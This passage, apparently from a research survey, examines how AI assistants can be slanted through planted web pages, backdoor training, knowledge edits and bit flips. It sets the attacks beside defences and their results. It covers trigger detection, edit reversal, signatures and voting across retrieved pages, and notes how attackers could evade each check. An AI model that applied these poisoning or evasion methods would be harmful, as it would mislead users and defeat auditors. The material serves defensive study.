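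A study of the 2026 Latvian election, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), complicates both explanations. It covers 18,263 answers from four assistants. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources owned or influenced by a hostile state, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Only 1% of these citations were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. They were most common in answers about well-documented subjects, where a data void can't explain them. The assistants seem to have cited these sources because of the language of the question. Most of the answers were factually correct, so a citation to a state outlet doesn't mean that the answer repeated a false claim.

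### What single cases show about frequency

The Apollo-9 and hot-dog title cases show that a false claim can get into a chatbot's answers. They provide almost no evidence of how often this happens, because nobody counted the failed attempts or the questions that got unmanipulated answers. Journalists have little reason to report failed attempts, which biases published cases toward successes, but those cases also leave out the most successful manipulation, which nobody would notice.

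Some reports document an attempt to manipulate chatbots' answers without showing that the answers changed. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a fake American think tank whose website published a hundred reports, totalling more than half a million words, within nine days. An advertising firm created the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The apparent aim was to make chatbots argue in Israel's favour.

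Audits count the failures, but their percentages apply only to the questions tested. Tang and colleagues based their questions on the titles of the network's own articles, which made assistants more likely to find those articles. Google objected similarly to NPR's test, saying that people rarely ask such questions. NPR did compare the chatbots with ordinary search results, which left false claims entirely unchallenged more often than the chatbots did. A case can also be hard to check later. Microsoft's Bing, for example, stopped producing AI summaries for the failed questions that NPR had shared with the company.

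A better estimate would start from a random sample of the questions people ask. The companies that run the chatbots have those records, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies publish aggregated data. Even that data would mainly reveal planted pages. None of the cases above shows that anyone slanted a public chatbot by spinning it, editing its weights or flipping its bits, but an outsider who saw only the answers would be unlikely to detect it.

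## Tests of defences that inspect training data or the model

Someone who can inspect the training data, test the model thousands of times or read its weights has a better chance of finding a slant than an outsider who sees a few answers. But most of these methods require knowing roughly where to look, and hardly anyone would think to check the name Ulvexa.

### Filters for training data

Developers can filter training data. A filter might flag words that occur suspiciously often, use a language model to judge each example, or look for groups of examples that differ from the rest. Any of these methods might catch a crude campaign to promote Ulvexa.

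Filtering the training data can't detect knowledge edits, flipped bits or hidden instructions, because they leave that data unchanged. The articles used to spin a model also contain no slanted text for a filter to find, so checking the training code would be more useful against that attack.

Filters can also fail when the training data does contain poison. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned data that survived all 11 data-level defences tested.

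### Comparing outputs with and without a name

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a test for spun models that needs neither the training data nor the weights. The tester doesn't need to know which slant the attacker chose, either. Inserting an ordinary company's name into a text should change a model's summary only a little, while inserting the trigger should change it a lot. The test works as follows:

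1. Run the model on a set of ordinary texts and keep the outputs.
2. Insert a candidate name into each text and run the model again.
3. Use a separate language model to convert every output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. Measure the distance between the two outputs for each text, and average the distances over all the texts.
5. Repeat this for every candidate name, and flag any name with an unusually large average.

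To decide what counts as unusually large, the tester computes an anomaly index for each name:

anomaly index = (x − M) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here x is the average distance for the name and M is the median of these averages across all names. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median gap between a name's average and M. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the averages follow a bell curve. The test flags a name if its index is above 2.24.

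Suppose that the median distance is 0.20, the median absolute deviation is 0.02, and the distance for Ulvexa is 0.35. The index is then

0.15 / (1.4826 × 0.02) ≈ 5.1

which is well above the threshold. In this example, the test would flag any name with a distance above about 0.27. It uses medians because a few extreme names barely affect them. An ordinary mean and standard deviation would both rise because of Ulvexa, which would make Ulvexa look less unusual.

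Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the test on three models, each with a different slant triggered by the name Twitter. The candidates were 40 Fortune 500 companies whose names BART treats as single tokens. The test picked out Twitter, but it also gave Facebook a high index. The researchers think this is because the two names have similar meanings. If so, such a false alarm might help a tester notice a slant even when the exact trigger name isn't on the list.

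Twitter was an easy case, though, because positive spin had worked about three times as well for it as for Studebaker. Studebaker might not have stood out. The threshold also produces false alarms. If the averages follow a bell curve, about one harmless name in 80 exceeds it by chance, so testing a list of 40 names would raise at least one false alarm for about four in ten clean models.

The test's biggest weakness, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge, is that the tester has to supply the names. After an initial run through all the test texts, each name requires another run, so 1,000 texts and 40 names produce 41,000 outputs. A list of large companies is easy to draw up, but it won't contain Ulvexa, and no list can contain a product that nobody has announced yet. The test is more useful to someone who already has a name in mind. A supplement maker could check whether a popular model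 disparages its brand, and a regulator who had heard complaints about Ulvexa could add it to the list.

The tester should probably compare Ulvexa with other invented names rather than with famous companies, because a strange word may change a summary more than a familiar one does, even in a clean model. A chatbot's answers also vary from one run to the next, so the tester needs to collect several for each text.

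An attacker who knows about the test can train the model to keep its outputs similar with and without the name, but this weakens the slant. In the setting that preserved the summaries best, 40.8% of summaries with the name were positive, slightly fewer than for the original model. In a less extreme setting, the share was 45.4%, about four points above the original. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not check whether their test would detect such a small slant.

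### Searching for an unknown trigger

A tester without a list could try to get the model to reveal its trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested this on six backdoored models by repeatedly feeding each model's output back to it as the next input. Sometimes a model wrote something close enough to its trigger to set off the backdoor at the next step. The loops found between zero and four of 11 types of trigger, depending on the model. The model that produced triggers most often did so about once every 14 steps, while two others did so about once every 190. The method might work even less well on a model spun to react when Ulvexa comes up in a text, since that model has no particular reason to write the name unprompted.

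Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, ran a much larger test on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights each. They assumed a defender who has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, such as hostile answers, but has no training data or clean copy of the model and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

A simple search worked best. A program inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into around 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often they caused the behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list. A defender who didn't know it could try every token in a model's vocabulary and still miss "Ulvexa", which most models would split into several tokens.

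A high rank doesn't always mean much either. In one model, 97% of the random tokens also caused the unwanted behaviour. Three methods that use gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one, and instead produced general-purpose strings that made the models misbehave. To tell such strings from planted triggers, Hughes and colleagues computed the ratio

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

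where c is the candidate and σ₁ measures how much a small change in the input can alter the weights' influence on the behaviour. Planted triggers usually brought the ratio down to 0.8 or less, while most of the misleading strings did not. This helps a defender check a suspicious string, but the defender still has to find it first.

Some of the models had no trigger apart from a person's name, which makes them the closest to the case of Ulvexa. Hughes and colleagues trained these models to be negative about Elon Musk whenever he came up, using hostile answers written by Claude. In the strongest version for each of six models, between 55% and 100% of the answers that discussed Musk were negative. The rate was at most 3% for prompts about other subjects. The share of negative answers about Musk did not depend on model size in any obvious way. It was 95% for the smallest model, 55% for one with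 12 billion weights and 100% for the largest. The slant also appeared when a prompt mentioned Musk only indirectly. For example, one model criticised the owner's erratic management when asked about Tesla's reliance on "gigafactories".

Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their benchmark, because a defender who doesn't already suspect the target won't find it by searching through tokens. Many defenders would check for Musk anyway, but not for Ulvexa. A defender who did suspect Ulvexa, however, would have fewer expressions to test than for Musk, because nobody refers to Ulvexa by a job title or through its other companies.

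A slant can also spread to related names, as it may have done from Twitter to Facebook. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained one of several phrases referring to Joe Biden. It also obeyed up to 97% of such requests with phrases referring to Donald Trump or Barack Obama. A defender who tested a few well-known supplements might therefore find signs of a slant towards Ulvexa, although a made-up word may have no closely related names in the model.

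General tests of ability mostly failed to reveal the tampering. The exception was TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. Models trained to be negative, either about Musk or in general, improved their accuracy on it by up to 10%. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating an unusual score as a warning. However, they measured the change against a model that had received the same training without the poison, and the defender they imagine has no such model.

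Deleting parts of the model to remove a slant without finding its trigger did not work well either. Where a trigger made the answers negative, deleting half of certain components cut the share of negative answers from 46% to about 26%, but it also lowered the score on a test of general knowledge from 0.58 to about 0.44. Deleting 90% of them reduced scores on that test to the level of chance and raised the share of negative answers to between 61% and 81%.

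A defender can also check each question as it arrives, which requires no list of names. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tested such a detector on a backdoored Llama 3.1 8B with a simple trigger. Given one input with the trigger and one without, the detector ranked the one with the trigger as more suspicious about 99% of the time. It was also nearly perfect when the trigger depended on a description of the user, where two older methods did little better than chance. A company running a chatbot could apply it to a question about Ulvexa without having heard of the product, but would need access to the model's weights. None of these tests involved a slanted opinion about a product.

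### Tracing and reversing knowledge edits

An edited fact leaves a more regular trace than a slant does, because methods such as ROME change particular weight matrices by a known formula. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to recover the inserted answer from the edited weights alone. They made 600 edited copies of a matrix, each with a different false fact. They placed these in the model one at a time and trained other weights in the same layer until the model, given a fixed and meaningless input, produced the inserted answer. On new edits, the method recovered the answer 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the model.

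If the seller had edited a model to say that Ulvexa comes from Switzerland, this method would produce "Switzerland" but not "Ulvexa". Working out what kind of fact the attacker inserted, such as a nationality or an employer, is harder. A separate classifier chose the right kind from 30 options for 65% of edits to GPT-2 XL and 27% of edits to Llama 3 8B.

Youssef and colleagues also reversed edits without knowing what they were. Their method relies on the fact that any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest:

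W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Here W′ is the edited matrix, each σ is the strength of a pattern, and the matching u and v are lists of numbers that describe that pattern. ROME adds one pattern, which is usually strong enough to dominate the first few terms. Youssef and colleagues deleted those terms, which requires neither training nor a copy of the original weights. The table shows the results for ROME, using the number of deleted terms that worked best for each model (11 to 15).

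| Model | Inserted answer traced | Original answer restored | Inserted answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99% | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-J | 98% | 80% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 63% | 26% |

The best result was for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several terms, so deleting only the first restored 5% of the original answers. Deleting 15 terms did not make the model worse at six tests of language and knowledge.

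The same procedure gives some indication of whether anyone has edited a matrix. Youssef and colleagues deleted between 0 and 15 terms and counted how many different continuations the model wrote for the same unrelated text. The average was 1.84 for edited versions of Llama 3 and 1.36 for the original, which is a small difference.

These results depend on the editing method. AlphaEdit changes the weights in a way that makes the inserted answer less prominent, and tracing then succeeded only 2% to 3% of the time. Restoring 64% of Llama 3's original answers required deleting 2,162 terms. Detection also depended on the editing method in a 2026 benchmark by Mao and colleagues. Their classifier detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy, but it needed training for each method and generalised poorly to methods it had not seen, so an attacker who uses an unusual method might escape detection.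 They also say that weight edits are hard to reverse without the original model, which is more pessimistic than the results in the table justify, at least for ROME.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that different ROME and MEMIT edits depend on the same small set of weights. They trained a single mask that blocks some of the edited weights. It reversed 80% of the edits it was trained on and over 70% of new ones. They conclude that editing suppresses the old fact without erasing it. A model has no old fact about Ulvexa, so reversing an edit about Ulvexa would only return the model to guessing.

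A defender who has both the original and the edited weights can sometimes also recover the name. ROME adds Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ to the matrix, where k is the key for the name. Multiplying this change by C leaves Λkᵀ, which gives the direction of k. In the toy case, the edit changed (1, 0) to (2, 9), a difference of (1, 9), and C had 9 and 1 on its diagonal. Multiplying the difference by C gives (9, 9), the same direction as Ulvexa's key, (1, 1).

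Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* to pick the edited names from a list of candidates. They found an average of at least 93% of the names in batches of 10 to 100 edits made with MEMIT or AlphaEdit. They present the method mainly as a privacy attack, since companies may edit a model to remove personal information, but they note that auditors could use it too.

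Like the outlier test, this method works only if the name is on the list. An attacker can also disguise the edit by mixing in the keys of unrelated names. For 100 MEMIT edits, this moved the targeted names from an average rank of 51, about the best possible, to 394, and the edits still worked. A defender who has the original weights can go back to using them, so the method is mostly useful for finding out what the attacker wanted.

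### Hashes, signatures and error-correcting memory

Users can avoid some of this inspection if they can confirm that they are running the weights a trusted developer released. Google (2025) makes this case for signing models, which lets users verify where a model came from and that nobody has changed it.

| Protection | What it catches | Whom it stops | Whom it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash check before loading | Any change to the file since the developer published the hash | Someone who alters the file in storage or during download | A dishonest developer; a lookalike site that publishes its own hash; someone who flips bits after loading |
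| Digital signature | The same changes, and files signed by someone else | A lookalike site as well, if the user checks who signed | A dishonest developer; someone who flips bits after loading |
| Error-correcting memory | Isolated flipped bits in the running model | Attackers using most known Rowhammer techniques | Anyone who slanted the model before loading; attackers who can flip several bits close together |

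The signature format from OpenSSF, an open-source security organisation, covers a model's weights and its other files, such as settings. A program computes a hash for every file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. If someone changes a single weight, the file no longer matches its hash, and if they change the hash too, the signature becomes invalid. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a free tool for this. To verify a model, the user must tell the tool whose signature to expect, so a user who trusts the wrong supplier gets no protection.

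Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* says that signing helps prevent model and dataset poisoning. Signing helps only against tampering that happens afterwards. Like a plain hash, a signature can't reveal a bias that was already there. If the seller of Ulvexa signed a spun model, the signature might at most help investigators identify who was responsible. The signature also stays valid if an operator adds a hidden instruction.

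Unlike these checks, error-correcting memory works continuously while the model runs. It stores extra bits so it can repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect a second. It stopped two earlier attacks on graphics cards, GPUHammer and GPUBreach, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. It would probably also have stopped Yan and colleagues' attack with 12 flipped bits, if those bits were in separate blocks.

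Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction, but TechSpot reports that doing so slows a card by roughly 10%. Tom's Hardware adds that error correction reduces the usable memory and isn't available on every card. In September 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto disclosed GPUThor, an attack that defeats error correction by accessing memory far more intensively than earlier attacks did. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* lists four affected Nvidia workstation cards, including the RTX A6000.

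Software can check the weights while the model runs. *SilentStriker* (2025), which presents a bit-flip attack, says that scanning billions of weights takes too many computing resources to be practical and notes that small devices often lack error-correcting memory. Constant scanning may be impractical on a phone, but occasional checks are more realistic on a server, because a model with 3 billion weights takes up about six gigabytes, which a modern computer can read in seconds. The attack could still affect any answers given between checks. *LM-Fix* (2025) proposes a lighter method of detecting flipped bits and repairing them quickly.

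Some large models may be harder to attack in this way because they use only part of their weights for each input and may move the rest in and out of memory. *SilentStriker* points out that this makes it difficult for an attacker to find the right weights and keep them corrupted.

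## Tests of defences that check sources when the model answers

Hashes and signatures can't detect a planted web page, because the page doesn't change the model. The company that runs a search assistant can instead check the pages each search returns. It can compare them with one another, look for signs of manipulation in the text, or investigate who published them.

### Voting across pages

A search assistant normally gives the model all the retrieved pages at once, so a single false page can sway the whole answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model answers from each page separately. One version works as follows:

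1. The model answers the question once for each page, or says "I don't know" if the page contains nothing relevant.
2. A program extracts keywords from the remaining answers and counts how many answers contain each one.
3. The program discards keywords that occur in too few answers.
4. The model writes the final answer from the surviving keywords, without seeing the pages again.

For short factual questions, a keyword survives if its count is at least

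min(0.2 × n, 3)

where n is the number of pages that produced an answer. Suppose that nine pages give Everest as the highest mountain and a planted one gives Mount Fuji. The threshold is 2, so "Everest" survives with a count of 9 and "Fuji" drops out with a count of 1.

Since each page can add at most one to any count, Xiang and colleagues could calculate the worst that an attacker could do. On 100 questions from a news quiz, Mistral 7B with RobustRAG got 71% right without an attack. For 38% of the questions, they proved that it would still be right whatever an attacker wrote on one of the ten pages. Two known types of attack, which succeeded more than 90% of the time in some tests without a defence, succeeded at most 15% of the time against RobustRAG.

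Reducing pages to keywords loses a lot of information, which hurts longer answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by selecting whole pages. The model again answers from each page separately, but a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. A program finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, and the model writes its final answer from those pages. If two sets are equally large, the program picks the one with higher-ranked pages.

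The table shows results for GPT-4o mini with ten pages. In the attack tests, one of those pages contained instructions to the model. The biography scores are out of 100, and GPT-4o judged both tasks.

| Defence | Short questions: no attack | Attack on first page | Attack on tenth page | Biographies: no attack | Attack on first page | Attack on tenth page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
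| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack. It takes more computing because the model runs once for each page and again for the final answer.

### When the only pages come from the seller

Both defences need honest pages to outnumber false ones. Xiang and colleagues say that otherwise even a person couldn't work out the right answer from the pages alone. In their main proof, Shen and colleagues assume that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the pages. If the contradiction checker never made a mistake, that limit would rise to just under half.

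Suppose a parent asks whether Ulvexa is safe for a child, and the search returns ten pages. Two are about Ulvexa, and the seller wrote both. The other eight are about other supplements, so the model answers "I don't know" for each, and those pages aren't counted. That leaves n = 2 and a threshold of 0.4. "Safe" has a count of 2, so the rule that eliminated Mount Fuji doesn't eliminate it. With only one page from the seller, "safe" would still pass, because its count would be 1 and the threshold would be 0.2.

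A page by an honest author might not help either. Suppose a pharmacist writes on a blog that Ulvexa is unsafe for children. The post contradicts both of the seller's pages, which agree with each other, so ReliabilityRAG would keep the seller's pages and remove the pharmacist's. If the seller had only one page, ReliabilityRAG would keep whichever of the two pages ranked higher.

Shen and colleagues trust the search ranking because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation, while Xiang and colleagues do not rely on it because attackers can manipulate it. Xiang and colleagues' caution seems justified for a made-up name, because so few other pages match the search that the seller's page may rank first. Guerra and colleagues expect data voids to be hard for defences that filter suspicious pages or combine independent evidence, because planted pages look ordinary and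 there are few independent pages to compare them with.

### Counting sources instead of pages

Agreement between pages is only strong evidence if some of the authors got their information independently. Suppose that the odds of Ulvexa being safe start out even, and that a favourable report is three times as likely if it is safe as if it isn't. After n independent favourable reports, the odds are

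3ⁿ to 1

Six independent reports would make the odds 729 to 1, but if all six repeat the same report, the odds should stay at 3 to 1. In a simulation in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a method that treated reports as independent quickly became less accurate as copies of one report multiplied. The simulation illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't measure how real assistants behave.

Real assistants do cite several versions of the same source, though. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, an assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All the answers had passed a correctness check, but 33.2% cited several pages that traced back to one original source.

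They developed a score from 1 to 7 for how well an answer uses its sources. The score depends on whether the main claim has a relevant citation, whether at least two sources support it, whether those sources are independent, and how the answer handles disagreement. A small model trained to assign this score matched the reference score in 83.9% of 1,160 test cases. When they used its scores to train another model to write better answers from the same pages, the average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19, according to a separate judge.

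The score measures how an answer uses evidence, not whether the answer is true. If all the support for a claim comes from one original source, an honest answer can't score above 3. Training on the score could teach a model not to treat the seller's two pages as confirming each other, but it couldn't provide independent evidence about Ulvexa.

It is also hard to tell that two pages share a source if someone has reworded them. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested groups of six false passages from one attacker. A filter that compared words caught every group of identical copies but none of the reworded groups. Filters that compared meaning could catch most of the reworded groups, but they also flagged some honest passages on the same topic. Rewording also made the tested model more likely to adopt the false answer.

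A large group of fake sources can defeat methods that give reliable sources more weight. *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (2026) analyses four methods that estimate a weight for each source and pick the claim whose supporters have the largest total weight. Every fake source adds to the false claim's total, so a large enough group can outweigh the honest sources. One of the methods has a small safety margin against a single fake source, but not against a group.

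### Keep, suspicious or filter

A page can also be manipulative without containing anything false. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, September 2026) presents GEO Defender, a defence against pages rewritten to attract citations from search assistants.

Its first stage is a small model that ranks ten pages and passes the top five to the chatbot. The researchers trained it on sets of three pages: an original, a version rewritten with a GEO method, and another honest page on the subject. It learned to rank both honest pages above the rewritten one.

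In the second stage, the chatbot receives a list of rules for deciding how to treat each page:

| Label | What the chatbot may do with the page |
|---|---|
| Keep | Use it as normal evidence |
| Suspicious | Use it only as secondary evidence or a fallback |
| Filter | Not use it at all |

A language model wrote the rules by comparing successful and failed answers in 36 training cases. Some rules describe signs of manipulation, and others describe signs of an honest page so that the chatbot doesn't reject too much.

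Li and colleagues tested GEO Defender on 88 questions with seven rewriting methods, for a total of 616 cases. Each case had nine ordinary pages and one rewritten page, and the attack succeeded if the answer cited the rewritten page. Honest-source use is the number of citations to ordinary pages, as a percentage of the number without an attack.

| Defence | Attack success, average of five models | Honest-source use, average | Attack success, GPT-5.5 | Honest-source use, GPT-5.5 |
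|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| Filter for unusual wording | 50.0% | 87.7% | 43.7% | 87.4% |
| General warning in the prompt | 47.0% | 83.3% | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% | 5.0% | 86.7% |

On average, GEO Defender made the models cite more ordinary pages. GPT-5.5 was an exception, with a drop of three percentage points. The rules seem to be the cause, because its honest-source use was 98.8% with only the ranking stage and 78.0% with only the rules. Either stage alone cut the attack's success rate to about 10%. Average answer quality hardly changed.

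Honest-source use can miss some losses because it counts citations without recording which pages received them. It was 105% for Claude Opus 4.8, so a model could ignore one honest page and make up for it by citing others.

The table doesn't show a bigger drawback, which is that honest companies could also lose citations. Every "attack" page was an ordinary page that the researchers had rewritten without changing its facts, and Li and colleagues accept that optimisation and manipulation use the same methods with different intent. If an honest company hired a consultant to improve its website and lost citations as a result, this test would count the loss as a success.

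The test also didn't include invented claims or data voids. If GEO Defender labelled the seller's page about Ulvexa as suspicious, the chatbot could still use it when no other source supported an answer, as would be the case here. The chatbot's instructions don't require it to tell the parent about the label.

### Text and publishers

Signals in the text are easy to collect but can be misleading. The filter for unusual wording flagged 15 of the 616 rewritten pages (2.4%) and 252 of the 5,544 ordinary ones (4.5%), so it was more likely to flag an ordinary page. Formats also change. The Chinese promotion network that Tang and colleagues mapped moved away from ranked lists, but its accounts kept coordinating their posts.

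Tang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the accounts that posted the pages. Platforms could screen accounts for the signs of coordination that revealed the network. Assistants could treat pages from linked accounts as one piece of evidence and merge copies before writing an answer. Merging would reduce the advantage of posting many copies without banning anyone, though they did not test how merging would affect the answers.

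A ban based on these signals would be riskier. The rule that found the network's accounts also matched 51 genuine news outlets that carry sponsored articles, and the researchers had to exclude them. Blocking every matching account would also have removed the outlets' ordinary reporting.

Account age is a weak signal. On Bilibili, the network included 250 accounts with old registrations that first posted in 2024 or later, and 69 that had resumed posting after a gap of at least a year. Most of the assistants also found the network's articles mainly through copies on other websites, where the original account's history helps only if the assistant can match the copy to that account.

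Checking a website's history has similar problems. A rule that trusted old sites would have favoured the site where Guerra and colleagues' planted pages did best. It would also favour anything a seller posts on an established platform and count against an honest company with a new website.

| Signal | What it misses | Honest publishers it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual wording | Fluent false pages | People who write unusually |
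| Signs of optimisation | Plain false pages | Companies that have improved their pages for search |
| Copied text | Reworded copies | Sites that republish other sites' articles |
| Age of the site or account | Planted pages on old sites or open platforms | New companies |
| Coordinated posting | One page from one account | News outlets that carry sponsored articles |

The last row matters most for Ulvexa. A seller with one product, one account and one page doesn't promote unrelated clients, copy titles or coordinate with anyone. Publisher signals are better suited to catching an agency that works for hundreds of clients.

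### Declining to answer or warning the user

An assistant that can't verify a claim could decline to answer, or say that the claim rests on a single source. Lee and Kim's results suggest that models often won't do this on their own. When the attacker's passages appeared among the ordinary search results, all five models declined less often than before the attack. When Lee and Kim ensured that passages with the right answer appeared too, four of the five declined more often than before the attack. Conflicting pages seem to make models decline more often, but the seller's pages about Ulvexa wouldn't conflict. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, only about a quarter of the answers that used or cited a planted page included a warning.

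Developers could instead require the warning. If the assistant found only one original source for a safety claim, it would have to tell the parent, for example, that all the information about Ulvexa's safety comes from its seller. Guerra and colleagues recommend flagging claims with little support in this way, provided assistants don't dismiss legitimate information that few people have written about. They think telling planted falsehoods apart from niche or emerging views may require human judgement.

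It isn't clear how much such warnings would help. Guerra and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that generic warnings offer limited protection, partly because people get used to them. Much of that research concerned other kinds of warning, such as browser security alerts and labels on AI-generated content. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly change what people chose. A parent might react more strongly to a warning that no independent source has confirmed a supplement's safety, since this concerns the evidence and not just the seller's motive.

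Defences that check sources would also hurt honest newcomers. Suppose that 100 new supplements have no independent coverage and that 95 of the sellers are honest. An assistant that declined to discuss any of them would leave out 95 honest sellers to stop five dishonest ones. A warning that the information comes from a single source would be accurate for all 100, though the honest sellers would still lose some customers.

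The drawback would be smaller if the warning depended on the question. A seller's own page is usually a reasonable source for a product's price or flavours, so an answer about those wouldn't need a warning. An answer about whether a supplement is safe for a child would still need one, because even an honest seller can be wrong about safety. A newcomer could also get rid of the warning by paying for an independent safety test, but it can't change the age of its website.
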